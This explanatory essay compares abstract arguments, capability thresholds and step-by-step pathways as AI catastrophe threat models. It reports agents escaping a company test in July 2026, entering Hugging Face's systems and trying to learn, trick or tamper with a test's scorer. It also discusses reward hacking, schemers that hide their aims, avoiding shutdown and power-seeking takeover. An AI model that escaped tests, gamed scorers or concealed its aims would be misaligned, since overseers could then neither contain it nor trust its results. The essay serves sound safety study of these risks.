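# How detailed should an AI catastrophe threat model be? Abstract arguments, capability thresholds and concrete pathways compared with observed incidents

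## What a threat model is and how its level of detail can vary

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including where the danger starts, what steps follow and what damage results. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers set out what an attacker might want and be able to do before deciding what to defend. Researchers, companies and governments now write threat models for catastrophes involving artificial intelligence (AI). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm.

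Some threat models consist of a few general premises about what capable systems will tend to do. Others follow one AI system through a series of dated events. The more abstract a threat model is, the more it leaves open about the system, the setting, the steps and the date. This makes it less likely to be wrong but harder to act on.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin objects that a threat implies somebody making it, while some AI harms have no clear culprit. AI safety researchers have mostly kept the older term, which causes few problems as long as a "threat" can include an accident.

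### The development model and the risk model

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into a development model of how people come to build a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system leads to catastrophe, in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. In *Threat Models (AI)*, the Alignment Forum's reference entry, Quinn and Pfau take this combination as the ideal.

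Shah's examples show what goes wrong when one part is missing. Researchers have long worried about a "utility maximizer", a system that always picks the action scoring highest on some fixed goal. The risk model is clear enough, with the system pursuing power, survival and resources because they help with almost any goal. It suggests remedies such as building systems that optimise less hard or that learn their goal from human behaviour. But without a development model, nobody can judge how likely such a system is. Language models, by contrast, are a plausible origin for powerful AI, but a threat model that stops there doesn't explain how the harm would occur and so identifies nothing to fix.

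Shah's own proposal specifies both parts. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills, an origin Shah thought more likely than not. When the world later changes, for instance because of a pandemic, the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Shah listed possible remedies, including deliberately searching for cases where a system adapts badly. He conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either part.

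A threat model can be precise about one part and vague about the other. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by DeepMind safety researchers, criticizes Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for lacking a development model, which made the report hard to turn into research questions. It praises the clear assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's account of an AI takeover, which does have a development model, but suggests that the training method she specified might be an unnecessary detail, since any method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. Unnecessary detail gives critics something to attack without strengthening the argument.

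### Three levels of detail

An abstract argument starts from general features of goals, training or incentives, without specifying a system or a route to harm. A threat model can instead start from a generic capability, meaning one that would help with many kinds of harm, such as deception, working without supervision or finding software flaws. The most detailed kind of threat model is a concrete pathway, which sets out the steps from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to the harm itself. Chin argues that the literature has too few pathways and that most warnings about human extinction remain vague.

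The same event can fit all three. Suppose an agent, an AI model that takes many actions in a row with tools and little human direction, enters an outside organisation's computers while taking a security test. Agents at OpenAI did this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

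- As an abstract argument: a system whose training rewarded high scores will take whatever access raises its score, including access that nobody meant it to have.
- As a generic capability: a model that can find and exploit software flaws unaided can get into computers outside its test.
- As a concrete pathway: an agent fails to solve its task by the permitted means, finds a way out of the test environment, enters the network of an organisation that holds something useful and copies it before anyone intervenes.

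Each sentence would give a safety team different priorities. The abstract argument is a reason to examine how developers reward a model in training. The capability version is a reason to measure hacking skill and restrict models above some level. The pathway is a reason to check whether the test environment has any outside connection and who is monitoring it. Only the pathway could be wrong about details such as how the agent got in.

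### Capability, propensity and opportunity

A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Its opportunity depends on the tools and connections it has and on the people or programs that watch it. The EU's code lists each separately. The capabilities it lists include offensive hacking and evading human oversight. The propensities include lawlessness, collusion with other models and misalignment, which means pursuing aims or acting in ways that developers or users did not intend. The code's term for opportunity is "affordances", which include access to tools and the degree of human oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code requires providers to look beyond capabilities when they search for risks.

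The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the evaluator METR borrows the terms means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against existing safeguards.

The three versions of the break-in differ on this point. The abstract argument is a claim about propensity. The capability version leaves open whether a model would use its skill unasked, and it also applies to a criminal who rents the model. The pathway needs all three elements at once. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of company safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do. They argue that capability is only a source of risk. A highly skilled model in a sealed environment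 may endanger nobody, while a weaker one with careless access could do real damage.

### What detail costs

Adding a step to a threat model can never make the scenario it describes more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires five independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. Although each step is likely, the probability that all five succeed is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

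Separate routes to the same harm make it more likely. If there are ten independent routes, each with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who dismissed each route as unlikely could therefore underestimate the total. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, calls a model conjunctive if the harm needs every condition and disjunctive if any one condition is enough. Real disasters can mix the two. For example, a disaster might result from conditions A and B together, or from C alone.

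Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is seldom realistic. Suppose the first step still has a 0.8 probability of success, but each later step has a 0.95 probability once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.33 to about 0.65. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it is 0.8. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, as when an early step alerts the defenders.

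When routes share a cause, the chance that at least one occurs is lower than if they were independent. For example, all ten routes might rely on one weakness that has a 10% chance of existing, and each might have an independent 50% chance of working if the weakness exists. Each route still has a probability of 5%, but the chance of at least one is just under 10% instead of 40%. At the other extreme, if no two routes can occur together, the chances add up to 50%.

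*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current risk models assume independence and that modellers can rarely justify this. AI abilities tend to rise together, so an AI model that is good at one stage of a cyberattack is probably good at the next. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would then understate the danger. But modelling the links takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten.

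Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known warning about long chains in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's method. Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster must judge each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded, and that people underestimate how much they would have learned from those successes. They also overlook alternative routes and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look impossible.

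Commenters reasonably objected that the name treats breaking a problem into stages as a fallacy, and one cited a forecaster's recollection that the top performers in a forecasting tournament constantly broke problems down this way. Carlsmith, for example, multiplied the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, and got a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He treated the figure as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen in ways that didn't fit his assumptions. The DeepMind reviewers still suspected a downward bias, since few people will give any single claim a probability near 100%.

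Readers of a long list of routes to catastrophe may overestimate the total risk if they treat the routes as independent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe to 18 of 24 kinds of risk. If those 18 were independent, at 10% each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 85%. The paper warns against this conclusion because the outcomes are probably correlated and the experts were not asked for the joint probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that its routes to extinction need not be independent, mutually exclusive or equally likely.

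More detailed models also need more evidence. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that today's data could support very fine-grained models, which may seem more accurate than they are when their inputs are guesses. They did not object to detail in general. An assessor judging whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear about that threshold, while one choosing between safeguards needs a model that traces the steps a safeguard might interrupt. Because any set of detailed scenarios covers only part of what could happen, the total risk across them is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate of the whole risk.

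### Choosing what to leave out

The same choice comes up when people argue that AI risk deserves attention. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, can argue in very general terms that transformative AI may plausibly arrive this century and that, if it does, influencing it is one of the best available ways to improve the long-run future. Or they can add a specific story of how AI goes wrong and argue that most of the future's value would be lost as a result. A critic who refutes the story has refuted only the specific argument, but sceptics sometimes treat disagreement about scenarios as a reason to dismiss the entire concern.

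The general case is more robust than a specific one, but it gives almost no guidance about what to do. Someone who accepts that AI will matter enormously might sensibly conclude that military use is the problem to work on. If a recruiter then steers them towards research on misaligned goals, the argument that persuaded them doesn't support the work they are doing. A general argument can show that the subject is important, but each line of work needs its own specific case.

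Threat models also differ in the distinctions they draw. Most lists of AI catastrophes separate misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment. In a 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo drew on research he had done at OpenAI and proposed dropping that division. He argued that as AI systems turn from tools into agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to act by itself, and what follows will look much the same whoever started it. The defences overlap too, since monitoring models and monitoring users require similar infrastructure, and detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to another plan resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

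Ngo found the division too coarse for policy. Terrorists and states might both use AI to make biological weapons. Worry about terrorists is a reason to restrict openly released models, but worry about states could be a reason to release them, since states will have the technology anyway and the models could help defenders. He suggested thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge. He gave no clear classification of these coalitions, beyond noting that they range from small actors to large ones.

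The overlap between defences is the stronger part of his case. The coalition fits some later events less well. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the July 2026 break-in most often joined in to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, which is hard to describe as a grab for power. A company also still has to know whether a person asked for the harm, because banning a customer does nothing about a model that acts without being asked. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) still puts catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment in separate families of scenario, though it notes that they can overlap.

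### Comparing a threat model with what happened

Six questions make it possible to hold a threat model of any kind against a real incident:

- Did it foresee the kind of behaviour, such as an agent leaving its test environment?
- Did it foresee the motive, whether a better score, self-preservation or a user's instructions?
- Did it foresee the setting, for example a company's internal test rather than a public product?
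- Did it foresee the scale, from a single agent to many hundreds?
- Did it foresee the date, or at least how capable models would be by then?
- Did it foresee the severity of the harm?

Severity is the hardest of these to check. As Jackson and colleagues observe, the catastrophes that risk models describe have not occurred. The record of near misses is also poor. An incident that kills nobody can support the early steps of a threat model but leave the last one untested.

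Vague predictions also look more accurate in hindsight. A forecast that AI systems will "seek resources" fits a break-in, a request for a bigger computing budget and an attempt to take over the world, so its author can claim success after any of them. Murray and colleagues make this point about words like "significantly", since a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute than a prediction that they will rise tenfold. An abstract argument that gives no date should therefore get neither credit nor blame for the timing of an incident. Detailed scenarios can also benefit from hindsight. When many are in circulation, one of them will probably resemble the next incident, and readers will remember it better than the ones that did not.

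## Abstract arguments from goals and training

Most abstract arguments about AI catastrophe claim both that training may give a system aims its developers did not intend, and that a capable system with almost any aim has reasons to gather resources and keep people from interfering. Different authors defend these two claims, and the evidence for each is different.

### Why most goals favour survival and resources

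In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Understanding and improving itself helps a system pursue its goals. As it improves itself, it will come to express those goals as a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and will protect that function from changes. It will also protect itself from harm and acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those that speakers had discussed at the conference.

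The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. His premises run roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
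3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue these instrumental goals, whatever their final goals are (the instrumental convergence thesis).

Bostrom discussed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He gave exceptions to most of them. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. One with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more knowledge. An agent may have no room to expand if rivals have already taken the available resources. But an agent with modest goals can still have an incentive to acquire resources. One that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that it had made them properly, as long as this had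 no downside for it and no other action looked better.

The argument is weakest in moving from the second premise to the fourth. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a goal can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue power may also stop well short of catastrophe. Predicting disaster requires the much stronger claim that many agents will seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state that seeks power may still give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere and need not destroy every competitor.

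Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance about its final goals by drawing its utility function at random. He finds that the claim holds under several definitions of power, but also proves that no convergent goal can rank every set of options. For example, if an agent must choose between a larger budget and a secret password, each gives it abilities that the other doesn't, so an observer who knows nothing about its final goals may be unable to tell which gives it more power. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It therefore predicts least about limited agents, which are the only ones observed so far.

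### How a training signal can reward the wrong thing

Instrumental convergence doesn't explain how a system would get a bad goal. The usual explanation begins with reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a system's actions and strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they score a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. In some situations, behaviour can score well on the proxy without achieving what the developers want. If a system finds such behaviour during training, the method strengthens it.

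Thorstad collects several small examples. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick, and it learned to tip the brick on end instead.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. During training, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests had led to much the same behaviour, so both would have earned about the same reward.

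The proxy argument doesn't require a system to seek power, and none of these systems did. It becomes a catastrophic threat model when combined with instrumental convergence: a flawed signal gives a system the wrong goal, and the system then gathers power to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

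Thorstad replies that language models understand human values too well for this. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that a little misalignment is not enough for a catastrophe, since even a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that values some other goal enough to outweigh that concern.

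His point about degree is good, and none of the laboratory examples comes close to that scale. The GPT-4o test is weaker evidence because it shows that a model can recognise what people would object to, while the proxy argument concerns which behaviour training strengthens. A model can recognise that its developers forbid tampering with a test and still tamper because similar behaviour has scored well. The incidents of 2026 include many cases of such reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

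In a stronger version of the proxy argument, a system comes to want the reward itself. The weaker version does not depend on this claim. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calls the stronger claim a confusion. He says that in modern reinforcement learning, the reward mostly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and nothing in the mathematics makes the network care about the reward. He wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally sought to maximise reward. The stronger version has more support now than it did in 2024, because agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many of them to find out how a test was scoring them.

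### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the original arguments "primarily philosophical" and built a formal model of an agent that allocates resources among the regions of its world. Tarsney notes that their results depend on detailed rules about how those regions work. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result.

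They worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

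Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, and its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it is instead in a room with two states and can move between them or stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The extra option raises the average even though the agent's goal is unspecified.

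The theorem compares sets of options by counting how many arrangements of rewards favour each. For example, an agent might care about its long-run average reward and be able to settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If the ten states have different rewards, shutdown gets the highest in a tenth of the possible arrangements, so in the other nine tenths the agent does best by staying on. In general, if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, and the environment meets some further conditions, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. Turner and colleagues applied this to Pac-Man. For most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's own score, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

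The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment, an optimal policy and the right kind of symmetry between sets of options. It also gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that policies learned in complicated environments are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They only conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later removed the need for optimality. Its result still relies on counting, but it covers any decision procedure that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its goal.

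Thorstad shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, each standing for something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give engineers an easy way to neutralise a dangerous agent. If that seems too easy, because a clever agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. The theorem therefore can't be used as a forecast, although its proof is still valid.

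### Possible goals and trained goals

Turner later rejected such arguments as evidence about trained networks, joking that his two papers had made him "an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He mainly objected to the claim that training will probably produce schemers, models that hide their real aims while appearing to share their developers'. Supporters had argued that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training, while an honest model needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers than honest models.

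Turner quotes a parallel argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Far more mathematical functions fit a set of training examples and fail on everything else than follow the general rule. If the number of possible solutions determined which kind a neural network was likely to learn, a network trained on examples of four-digit addition would almost certainly get new sums wrong. Real networks get them right because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Thorstad makes a similar point about people. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and the number of other crimes he could commit against her does not make him more likely to be a criminal.

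Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is invalid. According to Turner, Hubinger said his own arguments had counted parameterisations, the different settings of a network's internal numbers that produce a behaviour. Training might well find a behaviour more easily if more settings produce it. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count them. If so, nobody can use this method to show that scheming is likely or unlikely.

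The objection is also narrower than its title suggests, because Turner restricted it to models that are trained on large amounts of text and then lightly trained on human feedback. In the comments, a reader asked about systems that developers train at length to achieve outcomes in rich environments, until they become general-purpose agents. Turner accepted that such training might be dangerous, writing, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Today's agents are much closer to that description than the chatbots of early 2024 were.

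### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the abstract argument partly concrete by adding a date, a measure of damage and a probability for each step. Its premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.

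| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
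| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the disagreement is about the two lowest probabilities. Carlsmith put only 40% on alignment being difficult, partly because he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also put 40% on a trillion dollars of damage leading to the loss of human control, because that much damage is comparable to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which the world could survive and respond to.

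He did not treat the result as precise. With low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. To check whether the number of steps affected the answer, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These also gave about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version he posted for feedback, pointed out that a 5% estimate implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen.

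In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave a new total without new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had become more worried about misalignment or expected faster progress. Someone who regards the first two premises as already true but keeps his other four figures gets 9.9%, nearly double his original estimate, without any new evidence that AI systems will seek power.

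The date makes the argument easier to test. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". But he thought his premises were still too imprecise for a prediction market, and they don't describe a particular system or route to disaster. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) broke a closely related argument into claims that researchers could investigate separately. One claim concerned situational awareness, a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. Researchers can test for this without waiting until 2070.

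### Predicting the outcome without the route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a much more confident conclusion with far less detail about how it would happen. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know how or when, but argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the route to it is not. Someone playing a top chess program can confidently predict losing but can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. The book also tells a detailed story about a fictional AI to illustrate one possible route, not as a forecast. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2012 that the pursuit of instrumental goals was predictable but the specific actions were not.

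The chess analogy correctly shows that being unable to predict the moves is no reason to doubt the result, but it is less helpful for deciding how confident to be. People can trust predictions about chess because they have checked them against a huge record of games. Under the standard rating system, a lead of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%. No comparable record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

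In chess, one player's win is by rule the other's loss, so the analogy also presupposes the conflict that the argument has to establish. The proxy argument and instrumental convergence were meant to settle whether an AI system would want something incompatible with human survival. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the computers that the AI runs on, and a large enough handicap can make up for a difference in skill.

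Yudkowsky and Soares answer these points by arguing separately that present training methods produce strange preferences which developers neither choose nor understand, and that a much more intelligent opponent would find ways round humanity's early advantages. Their proposed remedy, an international halt to building such systems, would avoid the conflict. The analogy therefore supports a conditional claim: if a conflict occurs and the gap in ability is large enough, the weaker side will lose in some way it didn't foresee. Tarsney's result is similarly conditional, since it makes power-seeking easiest to predict in agents already close to absolute power. Estimating the probability of reaching that situation requires other arguments or evidence.

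### What could count against these arguments

Critics complain that abstract arguments fit almost any observation, even good behaviour, since a system that behaves well may only be waiting for a better opportunity. Carlsmith agrees that systems with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety. Defenders also concede limits to these arguments. *Instrumental divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, argues that random desires create only a bias towards particular choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving the direction of an incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, but accepts that a direction without a magnitude is "an incentive, not a prediction".

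The complaint is fair for systems that don't exist yet, but less so for current ones. If agents with a lasting goal repeatedly let themselves be shut down, even though they knew it was about to happen, could easily prevent it and had no reason to think anyone was watching, that would be evidence against instrumental convergence, at least for agents of that kind. The proxy argument is even easier to test. Researchers can leave a known flaw in a scoring system and measure whether training makes a model exploit it more often. In both cases the experimenter has to add a setting and an opportunity, which the original texts leave out.

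### Institutions and slow adoption

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments and the power-seeking theorem describe an agent and its options, but leave out almost everything about the companies that would deploy it and the regulators and customers who might object. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this omission matters a great deal. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to prove reliable in less important work long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. One that took its instructions as literally as Russell's cancer researcher would fail at that stage.

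Carlsmith's version does account for institutions. He gave a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar disaster would follow even if alignment proved difficult, partly because he expected earlier warning shots and strong pressure from markets and regulators. He weighed this against competition between developers and the likelihood that some would be careless. He and the two critics therefore disagree about how much caution to expect. That depends on how society behaves, so theorems about optimal policies can't settle it.

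A filter based on trial use also works badly against a system that behaves well because it recognises a trial. Nor does it cover use on the developer's own computers, where a company can give thousands of agents powerful tools long before the rest of the economy adopts them. The July 2026 break-in came out of a company's internal evaluation, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks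 with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right about the chasm, researchers will learn little from hacking and cheating on tests about whether a system could carry out the open-ended planning that a takeover would require. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the gap might not last long if a system can improve its successors. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, which is probably the most important factual disagreement between the two pairs of authors.

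### What the texts commit themselves to

The arguments are fairly specific about kinds of behaviour, but few of them cover where or when that behaviour would happen, or how much damage it would do.

| Argument | Behaviour | Setting | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources | Any sufficiently advanced AI system | None | None |
| Bostrom | Much the same, plus better technology | Mainly a superintelligence, especially one without rivals | None | Potentially unlimited |
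| Proxy argument | High-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted | Wherever the score and the aim come apart | None | From trivial to catastrophic |
| Turner and colleagues | Keeping options open, avoiding shutdown | Formal environments with certain symmetries | None | None |
| Carlsmith | Seeking power over humans | Deployed systems that plan and understand power | By 2070 | Over $1 trillion, then nearly all of humanity |
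| Yudkowsky and Soares | Pursuing alien preferences at humanity's expense | A superintelligence built with methods like today's | None | Everyone on Earth |

Carlsmith's argument is the only one here about catastrophe by a specific date. Until AI systems cause damage near the scale he specified, incidents are mainly evidence about his third premise, which concerns how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways.

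## Step-by-step risk models and dated scenarios

Carlsmith's six premises specify a date and a dollar amount of damage for a catastrophe, but they leave out most of the events that would lead to one. A pathway analysis adds these events, so people can ask what each one depends on and what might stop it. Some published pathways are diagrams or statistical models, and others are stories with dates.

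### How to build a pathway

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps, and risk estimation, which gives them a likelihood and a severity. Most existing work does only one of these. Estimates tend to cover whatever somebody happened to measure when there is no scenario to guide them, and a scenario alone isn't enough to judge whether a safeguard is worthwhile.

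Published methods differ in vocabulary but mostly follow the same order:

1. Name the hazard, such as a model that can find software flaws.
2. List the preconditions and the events that would have to follow, such as a criminal getting access to the model.
3. Mark the barriers that could stop each event, such as a filter on the model's answers or a well-defended target.
4. State the harm in a unit that people can compare, such as deaths or dollars a year.
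5. Estimate the probability of each step, if there is enough evidence to do so.

The tools for step-by-step risk modelling come mainly from nuclear and aerospace engineering. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and branches forwards, depending on whether each safety system works. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study applied both on a large scale for the first time.

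Suppose a triggering event happens once in ten years and causes harm only if two independent barriers both fail, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The expected rate of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. Halving either barrier's failure rate would halve the rate of harm, so engineers would next ask which barrier is cheaper to improve.

### Flowcharts, bands and networks

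Chin did the scenario part of this work for six risks: cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one example. In the cyber example, a developer releases a model with hacking ability, a malicious actor attacks with it, and the attack does serious damage. Early safeguards limit what the model can do, and later ones strengthen defences or contain the damage.

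This template works less well for some of the other risks. In gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work, which most people want, so nearly all the safeguards have to come later, such as protecting the incomes of people who lose their jobs. Environmental damage builds up continuously, with no single triggering event. Chin writes that geopolitical conflict "could be triggered by any event", so the "event" step doesn't identify a place to intervene. The flowchart for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin explains that people worried about this risk usually try to prevent superintelligence or align it, so they have less reason to describe what would happen afterwards.

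Each flowchart covers only one way a risk could unfold, and Chin gives no probabilities, so the flowcharts are best read as worked examples of how to ask the question.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards estimating risk in numbers. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in the Apollo space programme and is now standard in nuclear power. Engineers divide a plant into components, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. This doesn't work for a neural network, which has no parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

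They therefore make three changes to the method:

- Assessors start from a structured list of a system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (such as access to tools). They ask how each aspect could cause harm, whether because the system does something well or because it does it badly.
- They trace pathways in both directions, forwards from an aspect to a harm and backwards from a harm to whatever would make it possible.
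- They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind each judgement.

Tracing backwards from a harm is useful because an assessor who only works forwards from known abilities will miss a harm that begins somewhere else. Probability bands avoid the false precision of point estimates, but they quickly become wide when steps are combined. If three steps each have a probability known only to within a factor of ten, the product of the highest values is a thousand times the product of the lowest.

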